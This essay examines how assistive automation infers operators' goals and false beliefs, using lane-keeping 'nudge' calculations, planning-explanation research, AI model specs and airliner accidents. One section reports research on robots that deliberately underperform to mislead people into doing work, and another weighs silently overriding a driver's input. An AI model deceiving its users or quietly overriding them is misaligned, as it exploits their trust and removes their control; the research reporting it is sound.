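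That might be enough for a robot that only has to work out how much space to leave. But a driver who thinks steering assistance is on would relax their grip, and so would one who knows it is off but briefly trusts the straight road. A car that has to distinguish these two drivers would need more than that.

The software didn't predict the player's destination significantly better when it considered her beliefs. A player who walks towards a corner of the grid soon reveals where she is going, whatever she thinks of the robot. Beliefs mattered more in the nudge example, where considering them reversed the conclusion, because a nudge on the wheel is ambiguous unless the assistant accounts for what the driver thinks it does. The players' beliefs were also all correct, so the experiment shows that actions carry information about beliefs but doesn't test whether software can detect false ones.

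Brooks and Szafir suggest combining evidence from a person's actions with a prediction of what she believes based on what she has seen. The prediction would supply P(belief), the last term of the formula. An assistant is well placed to make this prediction because it has a record of when its mode changed and what it displayed at the time.

Favier, Shekhar and Alami show in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* how a robot can predict the false beliefs that its own actions will create. In their example, a person and a robot are cooking pasta together. If the robot salts the water while the person is in another room, she can't see that it has done so and may salt it again. She can see that the stove is on, so the robot needn't mention it. The robot works out in advance which of its actions will leave her with a false belief that affects the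 task, and either tells her about the action or delays it until she is there to see it.

Salting the water without the other person seeing is much like an indirect mode change. If steering assistance switches off while the driver is looking in her mirror, and the only sign is a small icon, the car can predict before she touches the wheel that she still thinks the assistance is on.

Recent systems similarly estimate what people believe about their surroundings. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, have a robot follow someone through a house in which many objects have moved. The robot estimates which objects she could have seen along her route and assumes that she remembers the others in their old places. It can then tell her about misplaced objects that matter for what she wants to do next. In *MindHelper* (2026), the robot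 also judges whether a false belief is getting in the way. When it detects that someone is wrong about where an apple is, it fetches the apple from the refrigerator only if the mistake stops him from finding it. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, did you read my mind?*, also model a collaborator's mental state to reduce false beliefs.

Kolb and colleagues' robot can't reliably see people's eyes at room distance, so it uses the direction of the torso as the direction of gaze. It also assumes that people take in whatever is in view. The Boeing 747 experiment showed that this assumption can fail even with precise eye tracking, since nine pilots looked at the correct mode label and did nothing. Interpreting the abbreviation VNAV ALT is harder than recognising an apple, so an assistant should be more cautious about what its operator has learned from a display than about what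 she has noticed in a kitchen.

### Why actions alone are often not enough

When the driver has nudged the wheel but not yet let go, two explanations account for most of the probability. Either she wants help and thinks it is still on, or she wants control and knows the nudge will give it to her. The odds between these two were about 1.6 to 1 before the nudge and 2.1 to 1 after it. The nudge made the other two combinations unlikely but did little to separate these two, because it was almost equally likely under both. If drivers of both types had nudged with a probability of 0.7, the odds would not have changed even after a thousand nudges.

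Researchers call this an identifiability problem. It arises even in the simpler case of inferring the goals of someone who understands her situation perfectly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme example of a person who is indifferent to every outcome and so could reasonably do anything. Allowing for false beliefs makes the problem worse. Reddy and colleagues point out that if their software observed people on only one task, a belief that every button led straight to the target could explain everything those people did.

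They reduced the problem by using several tasks, since no single strange belief of that kind can explain a person's behavior when the target changes between tasks. They also tried restricting the estimated beliefs to results that some real action could produce. In the grid, this helped when the user's mistake was the same in every square, but had mixed effects when the mistake varied between squares.

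Knowing the goals was important too. Reddy and colleagues also tested a version of an earlier method that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than their software, which first learned the beliefs from tasks with known goals. A carmaker could likewise study situations in which the driver's goal is obvious. For example, a driver who steers round a pothole and immediately lets go of the wheel almost certainly expects the car to take over again.

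*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing people with the same goal in two suitably different environments is typically enough to determine the goal, apart from a constant that doesn't affect their choices. But the proof assumes that the people know how each environment works. If a driver is wrong about what steering assistance does on both straight roads and bends, watching her on both may not reveal what she wants.

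Extra observations can even do harm if the assistant has the wrong theory of how people behave. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that any simple theory will be wrong to some extent, and works out how far behaviour can depart from several standard theories before the inferred goals become unreliable. In the nudge example, if the assistant assumes drivers know the rule, each nudge would make it more certain that this driver likes to steer for herself.

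A different kind of evidence is more useful than more of the same, provided that the competing explanations predict different results. When the driver let go of the wheel, the odds between the two main explanations rose from 2.1:1 to about 25:1, a far larger change than another nudge would have produced.

A question can be almost as informative. Suppose the car asks whether to keep steering assistance on, and drivers' answers match what they want 95% of the time. If this driver says yes, the chance that she wants control falls from 31% to 2%. The chance that she holds the false belief also rises, from 61% to 82%, although the question wasn't about her beliefs. This is because few drivers who wanted help and knew the rule would have nudged the wheel.

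Brooks and Szafir, however, consider questions intrusive and potentially inefficient, and a driver may have only a few seconds to answer. A question can also change the belief it is supposed to reveal, since asking whether to keep steering assistance on suggests that it might turn off. That may help the driver, but her next action will then be poor evidence of what she believed before.

Tracking an operator's gaze doesn't interrupt her, but it shows what she can't have learned more reliably than what she has. A driver who hasn't looked at the steering icon since it turned grey can't have learned of the change from the icon, but a driver who has looked may still have missed it. Even the first conclusion depends on tracking her gaze correctly, which the camera in the Philadelphia crash failed to do.

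The assistant can also prompt an informative action from the operator by showing what it has inferred. Liu and colleagues found that people often couldn't tell what an assistive system had inferred they wanted. In their simulation, 20 people steered towards one of two neighbouring targets while software helped. The researchers paused the task halfway and asked whether the software had understood their goal and which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants said that it had understood in 38% of trials and correctly named the target it had inferred in 54%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

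Liu and colleagues then made the software choose movements that were much more typical of someone heading for the inferred target than for the other one. It sometimes took a less direct path to make its destination clear. Both figures rose to at least 96%. In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, participants put 27% less effort into the controls with this approach, but the task took 12% longer.

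An operator who can see the assistant's guess can correct it early, and if she doesn't, that is evidence that the guess was right. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) found that showing people the inferred goal helped them and the robot settle on a shared goal faster. But Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the software is confident and wrong, and they warn that their approach could then make the mistaken guess more noticeable and harder to ignore. In their system, letting go of the joystick gives the robot full control, so a user who let go because she was confused would hand control to the software just when its guess most needed checking.

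## Choosing how the assistant should respond

An assistant can estimate what its operator wants and believes, but it usually has to act before it is sure of either. When the driver of the three-state car nudges the wheel, the car can respond in five broad ways.

The assistant can carry out the literal input and stop steering. This is the right response if the driver knows the rule and needs the result at once, for example because she is swerving around a fallen ladder. It also keeps the car predictable, because the car's behaviour depends on the input and the mode rather than on a guess about what she wants. It goes wrong when the driver expects the input to do something other than what it actually does. The case for it is strongest when such misunderstandings are rare or the assistant is bad at recognising them.

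The assistant can compensate, which here means keeping the steering on because the driver seems to want help. This suits an obvious slip with high stakes and no time to discuss it, provided that the assistant is confident about her goal and able to achieve it. If the assistant guesses wrong, a driver who wants control has to fight the wheel. Even if it guesses right, whether a nudge works now depends on an inference she can't see, so she has no simple rule to learn.

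The assistant can conform, which means behaving as the driver already believes it behaves. Compensating means doing what she wants. The two usually lead to the same action, but they differ if she knows that a nudge of the wheel cancels the automated steering and then knocks the wheel while reaching for her coffee. Compensating would keep the steering on because she still wants it, while conforming would turn it off because she expects a nudge to do that.

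Designers can often make a car behave as drivers commonly expect by changing the rule it follows, without inferring anything about the individual driver. The rival cars that NHTSA tested resume steering once the driver stops steering, which is roughly what a driver with the false belief expects. This approach fails when the car can meet the expectation only some of the time. Drivers who learn that the steering always comes back will rely on it even where the lane markings are too worn for the car to steer.

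The assistant can correct the operator's belief by telling or showing her what the nudge did. This is most valuable when she has time to take in the correction, can act on it and will need the knowledge again. But she may miss the message or get it too late, and people who get too many messages learn to ignore them. Some false beliefs aren't worth correcting. The cooking robot that Favier and colleagues describe may also clean the counter while its partner is out of the room, but it doesn't need to tell her, because the counter has no effect on the pasta.

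Finally, the assistant can hand back control safely by continuing to steer while it gets the driver's attention, and stopping only once she has shown that she has taken over. This works best when the assistant has several seconds before it reaches a limit and the driver is fit to drive. It fails if the car treats a hand resting on the wheel as a sign that she is ready, or if she never responds. The car then needs a fallback such as slowing to a stop, which is dangerous in a fast lane.

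### Putting numbers on the nudge

The best choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be. The probabilities below come from the earlier calculation for a single nudge, and the losses are invented. A loss of 100 stands for a car that nobody is steering, and a loss of 40 for a driver who has to fight the wheel.

| What the driver wants and believes | Probability | Cancel silently | Keep steering silently | Cancel with an alarm |
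|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants help, thinks a nudge leaves it on | 0.580 | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Wants help, knows a nudge cancels it | 0.109 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wants control, thinks a nudge leaves assistance on | 0.031 | 5 | 40 | 2 |
| Wants control, knows a nudge cancels assistance | 0.280 | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| **Expected loss** | | **58.7** | **12.4** | **9.9** |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. For the alarm, that is 0.580 × 15 + 0.109 × 5 + 0.031 × 2 + 0.280 × 2, or about 9.9.

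Silent cancellation, the literal response, is by far the worst. An assistant that acted only on the most likely explanation would silently keep steering, since that does no harm if the explanation is right. Sounding the alarm is slightly better overall than silently steering because its result is never very bad.

That advantage disappears if the driver can't react in time. If the alarm's loss in the first row is x, its expected loss is 0.580x + 1.2, which reaches 12.4 when x is about 19. On a bend at 70 mph, the car might leave its lane before she understands the alarm. If that raised x to 50, the alarm's expected loss would be about 30, and silently keeping the steering on would be much better.

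The assistant also has more reason to stay silent when it is more confident in its inference. If she takes her hands off the wheel after the nudge, the probability that she wants help and thinks it is still on rises to 94%. Even if x is still 15, the expected loss from silently keeping the steering on falls to 1.7, while the alarm's rises to 14.3. So the case for silent compensation is strong when the assistant is probably right, can do the job and would only add danger by switching off first.

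The calculation so far leaves out later nudges. If the car silently keeps steering, a driver with the false belief will still have it next time, when the paint may have worn away. We add a loss c for leaving that belief in place to the two rows where she holds it, which makes the expected loss of silent steering 12.4 + 0.611c.

Suppose reacting to the alarm is fairly hard and x is 30. Without c, silence is better, with an expected loss of 12.4 against 18.6 for the alarm. With c included, the alarm is better once c exceeds about 10, the expected loss from a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 later. This assumes that every driver who hears the alarm learns the rule. If only half do, c has to exceed about 20.

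A safe handover, in which the car announces that it is about to stop steering and waits until the driver is holding the wheel firmly, can avoid much of this dilemma. If the loss is 5 in the rows where she wants help and 8 in the rows where she wants control, the expected loss is 5.9, lower than for any of the other three responses. The handover becomes worse than the original alarm if the delay raises the loss for drivers who want control above about 21, as it might if they are swerving around that ladder. The car must also be able to keep steering for a few more seconds.

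### The smallest explanation that works

If the assistant corrects a belief, it has to decide how much to say. The driver may be wrong about lane markings, the steering motor and much else, but she doesn't need every correction to understand why the car has started to drift. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of changes to a person's model of the robot. They look for the smallest set that makes the robot's plan the best one under the person's updated model. They call this model reconciliation.

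One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block from one place to another. It may topple over if it moves before tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The person thinks Fetch can move without tucking first, so the tuck looks like a waste of time.

She doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The smallest explanation includes only the need for a tucked arm, because that is enough to make the plan look right.

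In symbols, let H be the person's model of the robot, E a set of changes to it, and C(π, H) the cost of plan π according to that model. The software looks for the smallest E for which

C(π, H + E) = the lowest cost of any plan that works in H + E.

The search starts from the person's model and tries changes until the plan is the best one according to the changed model. Every change must bring her model closer to the robot's, so an explanation can leave things out but can't add anything that contradicts the robot's model.

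An explanation can still fail because of what it leaves out. If someone later tells her that Fetch must lower its torso before moving, the original plan will look wrong again, because she doesn't know that tucking lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stronger kind of explanation that still holds after she learns such facts, but it has to include more information. For the driver, "your nudge turned the steering off" is enough to explain why the car is drifting. But if she takes that to mean everything is off, she also needs to know that speed control is still running.

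There may be more than one smallest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some explanations more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

### Explaining or acting as expected

A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects, but this may be expensive or impossible. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches by choosing the plan and explanation that minimise

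size of E + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan).

Both plan costs come from the robot's model. α sets the penalty for using a worse plan. When α is 0, the robot picks the plan that needs the least explanation. When α is large, it follows its own best plan and explains as much as that plan requires.

In one demonstration, a robot had to take a photograph inside a damaged building while a commander outside relied on an old map. The robot's best route ran through a gap where a wall had collapsed, and justifying that route to the commander required three corrections to the map. The robot could instead clear some rubble and take a route closer to the one the commander expected, which required only one correction. Some explanation was unavoidable because the commander's preferred route was blocked.

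In a larger set of similar problems, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 map corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, and plans that matched the person's map cost 16 and needed none. Putting these averages into the formula suggests that the robot should follow its best plan and explain it fully when α is above roughly 0.5, act as the person expects when α is below about 0.13, and compromise in between. The averages come from different sets of problems, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

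A second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), describes the experiments behind these figures in more detail. Twenty-seven people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly. Participants requested explanations less often when the plan matched their own map, but still did so about a third of the time, perhaps because checking a route by eye is hard work.

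In a separate experiment, 22 people played the robot and corrected a teammate's map. When the instructions didn't limit them, they mostly marked every difference between the maps. When they were told to give as little information as possible, most of them gave the smallest complete explanation. So people can keep explanations this short, but they don't seem to do so by default.

These results are encouraging for an operator who suspects her model is wrong. The players knew their maps might be out of date and had a button for requesting explanations, whereas a driver with mode confusion has no reason to ask. The software also had an exact copy of each player's map, but after a single nudge, the car's estimate of the probability that the driver holds the false belief is only 61%.

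The formula also has no equivalent of c. It penalizes the robot for a longer route and for a longer explanation, but not for leaving the person with an outdated map. This makes acting as expected look better than it is when the person will use the map again. There is still a good case for acting as expected temporarily. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that a robot with newly updated software could reveal its new abilities gradually and otherwise behave as before, to avoid alarming the person working with it.

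### Should the assistant obey?

If the assistant silently keeps the steering on, it overrides the driver's input, which is an obvious reason to object. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) work out what would be lost if machines were never allowed to override people.

In their model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders and the robot chooses whether to follow each one. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is, and she sometimes gives a poor order. The robot learns what she wants from the orders themselves. The advantage of letting it choose is

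Δ = expected value of (reward from the robot's choice − reward from following the order).

They prove that Δ is never negative for the best possible robot with a correct model of the person, because it can always follow the order when it finds no better action. They also prove that this robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by choosing for itself, although it takes longer to learn from her.

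The result depends on the robot having a correct model of what the person cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of those things disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Including irrelevant things in the model did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than a blindly obedient one.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. With the right method of estimating what the person wants, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot should keep obeying. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but for now should "err on the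 side of obedience".

That advice is hard to apply to the nudge. The people in this model know what their orders mean and make only random mistakes, unlike a driver with a false belief. Also, if obeying means applying the machine's own rule to the input, the obedient response is to cancel silently, which has an expected loss of 58.7.

Milli and colleagues' own examples suggest that erring on the side of obedience is good advice about whose wishes should prevail, but doesn't settle what those wishes are. They say that a car going too fast in the snow should give way when its owner tries to take over, but that a car should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The child has operated a control without meaning to give an order. The driver who nudges the wheel may have given a different order from the one the car registered. In that case, an alarm or a safe handover follows the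 advice better than either silent response, because the driver finds out what is happening and can choose.

### When an assistant benefits from a false belief

An assistant that can predict what someone will believe can also choose actions that mislead them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how this can happen without anyone programming the robot to deceive.

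In one imagined example, a person and a robot are setting a table. Each can carry up to two plates at a time. Both want more plates on the table, but each would prefer the other to do the carrying. The robot could easily bring two plates but brings one. The person assumes it is doing its best, concludes that carrying is hard for it, and fetches the rest herself.

Losey and Sadigh calculate the outcome over two turns. If the person knows how little carrying plates lowers the robot's score, the robot brings four plates, and it scores 2.4 while she scores 4. If she trusts the robot, it brings one plate and she brings two. The robot's score rises to 2.8, hers falls to 2, and three plates reach the table instead of four. Suspicion protects her only if she also has a good idea of what the robot can do. A fully rational person who starts out very uncertain about the robot's abilities also ends up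 carrying the plates.

They then asked ten people to help a simulated robot balance a pole on a moving cart. In one condition the robot always helped. In the other it began by pushing the pole off balance so that people would take over, because its goals included getting them involved. People did more of the work in this second condition (p < 0.001), though the pole stayed up for less time (p < 0.05).

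Participants were also wrong about the robot's goal but felt about as sure that they understood it. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright, which was its goal, fell from 5.60 to 3.45. Their ratings of how well they understood its aims fell only from 5.45 to 5.05, which was not statistically significant. An assistant therefore can't rely on operators to report that it has misled them.

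Losey and Sadigh suggest that robots that mislead people could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can stop patients from making an effort. In one of their simulations, a robot that misled its partner improved the outcome for both of them. A patient might agree in advance to be misled, but a driver who buys steering assistance has not.

The plate-carrying robot gains from the false belief because its interests differ from the person's. A carmaker could create a similar conflict by training an assistant to maximise the time that drivers leave it switched on, since a driver who overestimates the assistance is likely to use it more. But an assistant can leave someone misinformed even without such a conflict. In the nudge calculation, all the losses are the driver's, yet staying silent still comes out as the better choice in some cases when c is left out. Including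 c makes an assistant count the harm from false beliefs, and c has to cover beliefs that the assistant's own actions create as well as those people already hold.

### Who has the last word in the cockpit

Airbus and Boeing are known for differing on how far a computer may overrule a pilot. On modern Airbus airliners, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements and normally enforce hard limits. They keep the aircraft from stalling or banking beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the stick. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can go further by pushing harder.

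Hard limits let a pilot in an emergency pull the stick all the way back without worrying about overstressing the aircraft. Soft limits let the pilot override the computer if it is working from bad data or the designers didn't foresee the situation. It is hard to tell from accident rates which is better, because aircraft with hard limits differ from those with soft limits in many other ways.

A false belief can defeat either approach. Airbus computers drop some of their protections after certain failures, so a pilot who is sure the aircraft can't stall may be wrong when that mistake is most dangerous. Boeing's approach gives the pilot the final say, but he has to know what he is overriding. 737 MAX crews could cut power to the motor that MCAS was using, but that was little help to a crew who didn't know MCAS existed. Boeing also doesn't let the pilot's input prevail everywhere, as the disabled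 go-around switch at Dubai showed.

The soft limit is attractive for a lane-keeping car because overriding it doesn't switch it off. When a 777 pilot pushes past the bank limit, the protection stays on and acts again once he eases off the controls, whereas a Tesla driver who overrides Autosteer turns it off.

### Published rules for AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have begun to publish rules about literal instructions and inferred wishes. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions as well as interpret their specific instructions.

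According to the Model Spec passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails where people most need its abilities, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs. The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has made.

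This nearly rules out silent compensation, at least when the user has time to reply. Suppose someone asks an assistant to delete a folder, wrongly believing that the assistant keeps a backup. Deleting the folder would follow her instruction literally, and secretly making a backup first would match what she believes. The Spec's approach favours telling her that there is no backup and asking whether to go ahead. This takes a few seconds, which hardly matters here, but a driver might have only those few seconds to act.

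Under the Spec, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Truthfulness alone wouldn't protect the user in this example, because an assistant could delete her folder without saying anything false. The assistant also needs to correct her mistake without being asked. The Spec's instruction to bring up overlooked consequences covers this if the model recognises that she has overlooked one.

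In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It also asks Claude to respect a user's decision after voicing any concerns, and not to lie about itself or its reasoning, though Claude may decline to share some information. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's preference for rules of action.

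OpenAI defends that preference in *our approach to the model spec*, arguing that models should follow a chain of command because letting them choose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good would make the company an arbiter of morality. This argument concerns conflicts of values, so it has less force against an assistant that departs from an instruction only because the user has misunderstood what the instruction will do.

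KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the Spec also tells models to make errors and risks visible and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. It quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The nudge would be a difficult case, because the driver's wishes are unclear and asking her uses up the time she needs to act.

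## How compensating automation can deepen the confusion

The nudge calculation included the harm of leaving the driver's false belief in place. Accident investigations show that this harm can be large and can arise in three ways. Compensation can hide a growing problem until the assistant can no longer contain it (masking). It can work against an operator who is trying to take over (opposition). It can also make a wrong mental model produce the right results, so the operator has no reason to change it (preserved belief).

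### Masking: a problem that grows out of sight

Suppose a disturbance is pushing a vehicle off course. It grows by 1 unit a second, and the operator notices when the vehicle's error reaches 2 units. Without help, she notices after 2 seconds. With an assistant that can cancel up to 10 units, the vehicle stays on course for 10 seconds and she notices after 12. By then the disturbance is 12 units, six times as large as when she notices it without help.

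If the assistant keeps working at its limit, she has to deal with only the 2 units it can't cancel, but if it switches off, or she switches it off to take over, she suddenly has to deal with all 12.

The assistant is still useful. If the disturbance had stopped growing at 8 units, it would never have troubled her. Even when the disturbance is too big to absorb, the assistant delays the trouble by ten seconds. She could use that time to find the cause, but the assistant masks the disturbance, so she doesn't know to look.

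On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The other engines pushed the nose to the right, which also made the aircraft tend to roll right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not use the rudder, the surface on the tail that would have dealt with the uneven thrust directly. The flight data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show the autopilot running out of room:

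| Time after the engine flamed out | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds before | 7° left | 2° left |
| 28 seconds | 20° left | 3° left |
| 61 seconds | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | 3° left |
| 76 seconds | At the limit | Level |
| 111 seconds | 22° left | 23° right |
| 128 seconds | Captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For the first minute, the captain's horizon display showed the aircraft almost level, and the heading had barely changed. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only visible sign of trouble was the control wheel turning by itself. The captain's hands were not on the wheel, and pilots don't normally check it.

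The pilot was watching the airspeed and disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The wheel returned to centre, and the aircraft rolled on to its back and dived. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". This describes the first minute well and explains why the problem was already large when signs of it appeared. But the horizon display then showed the aircraft rolling right for about 50 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, and he missed it because he was preoccupied with the engine and the airspeed.

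The compensation also added to the distraction. Holding the wings level without the rudder made the aircraft fly slightly sideways, which increased drag and slowed it further.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: the autopilot held the path and lost the speed

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam with a faulty radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground. The altimeter read minus 8 feet, so the autothrottle, which relied on it, entered a mode meant for the last moments of a landing and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot was using a second, working altimeter and kept the aircraft on the normal path to the runway.

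According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), as the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. This reduced the aircraft's speed further. Without the autopilot, the aircraft would probably have started to sink below the path, which might have alerted the crew.

The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet and roughly 107 knots, the control columns began to shake, warning that a stall was close. The crew could not recover in time, and nine people died, including all three pilots.

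*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), written for the Safety Board, explains why the crew may have had no reason to suspect the autothrottle. They were above the proper path and had to slow down while descending, so they wanted idle thrust. For 70 seconds the automation did what they expected. The display read RETARD, a label that also appears in an ordinary descent.

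The crew knew that the left altimeter was malfunctioning. But they were using the right autopilot, and they could not have learned from Boeing's pilot documentation that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter. To discover the problem, they had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down. Dekker points out that people find it very hard to notice that something hasn't happened.

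The Dutch Safety Board put more weight on the crew's failure to monitor their speed and the angle of the nose. The cues were there, including a frame around the airspeed that began to flash at 126 knots. But the crew were also working through the landing checklist later than they should have been, and had been misled about which instrument mattered. Closer monitoring could have saved them, as could accurate documentation if it had led them to disconnect the autothrottle.

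### Sriwijaya Air 182: a wheel that pointed the wrong way

On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 was climbing out of Jakarta when its right thrust lever stuck. The autothrottle pulled back the left lever to compensate, and the uneven thrust began to roll the aircraft to the left. The autopilot was set to turn right, so it turned the control wheel further and further right until it reached its limit, but the aircraft still rolled left.

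When an alarm warned that the bank was too steep, the captain turned the wheel left, which made the bank worse. All 62 people on board died. Satcom Guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022), by the avionics engineer Peter Lemme, suggests that the captain saw the wheel turned to the right and thought the aircraft was banking too far that way. The investigators listed the mismatch between the wheel and the roll as one of the contributing factors, according to AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021, lost height*.

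This complicates the lesson of the 747 accident, where the wheel would have helped if the captain had looked at it. A control that moves with the autopilot's corrections is useful only if the pilot understands that it shows those corrections. If he thinks it shows which way the aircraft is banking, it can lead him to do the opposite of what is needed.

### Opposition: when the assistant fights the operator

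An autopilot holding a climb will correct anything that pushes the nose down. This helps when the push comes from a gust of wind, but when it comes from the pilot, the autopilot must yield or it will counteract his input.

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, accidentally triggered the go-around lever while flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 1996). The crew still wanted to land, so he pushed the control column forward to get back down to the approach path. The crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still active.

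The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot could also move the whole horizontal stabiliser, which sits in front of the elevators and is slower but more powerful. While the first officer pushed the nose down with the elevators, the autopilot drove the stabiliser the other way, from about 5 degrees to more than 12 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. In this mode, pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot.

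For a while the first officer's push on the column and the autopilot's movement of the stabiliser roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft's path showed little of how far the stabiliser had moved. The first officer could feel that the column was unusually heavy, but he kept pushing. The crew disconnected the autopilot about half a minute after engaging it. It no longer counteracted his push, but the stabiliser stayed where it was.

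As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, found that he could not get the nose down and decided to climb away after all. With the stabiliser and the engines both raising the nose, the aircraft pitched up to more than 50 degrees, stalled and crashed. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

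The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the crew did not sufficiently understand the mode change or how to override the autopilot, and that they had no direct warning that the stabiliser and elevators were working against each other. Better knowledge would have helped, but the crew would have had to recall it while struggling with the controls.

An earlier warning came on 11 February 1991, when an Interflug Airbus A310 was going around at Moscow and a pilot pushed the column forward to limit the climb. The autopilot responded by moving the stabiliser nose-up. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft pitched up until it was almost vertical and stalled repeatedly before the crew recovered it.

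Airbus later offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode if the pilot pushed hard enough, except close to the ground. Airbus recommended the change but did not require it, and China Airlines had not yet modified the aircraft that crashed at Nagoya.

A Tesla driver who turns the wheel firmly switches off Autosteer, which she may want to keep on. In the A300 at Nagoya, by contrast, the autopilot stayed on when the first officer pushed hard against it. Requiring that a firm input always override the assistant isn't enough, because the operator also needs to know whether the override has worked and what the assistant will do next.

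Automation also counteracted the crew's input at Amsterdam. When the stall warning began, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward by about half their travel. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted the push. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. Nobody pushed them fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began. The Dutch Safety Board judged that the aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had carried out the recovery correctly and at once.

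### Preserved belief: when a wrong picture keeps working

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is already pitched steeply up, the engines create extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, so the pilot needs less force on the column to raise the nose further. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions, so that the MAX would handle more like its predecessor, but left the system out of the pilots' manuals.

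A pilot who believed that the MAX naturally handled like the earlier 737 would therefore have predicted correctly how it felt to fly, but misunderstood why. He would not have discovered his mistake by flying the aircraft as long as MCAS worked properly. Many omissions from a mental model are harmless, but this one mattered when MCAS failed.

MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false high reading, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches on his control wheel, but each time MCAS started again a few seconds later. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

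Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond. The aircraft's previous flight only partly supports this. That crew had the same fault and did not know about MCAS either, but they cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser, as an extra pilot in the cockpit had suggested, and landed safely. They solved the problem without understanding its cause, but they had help that the next crew lacked.

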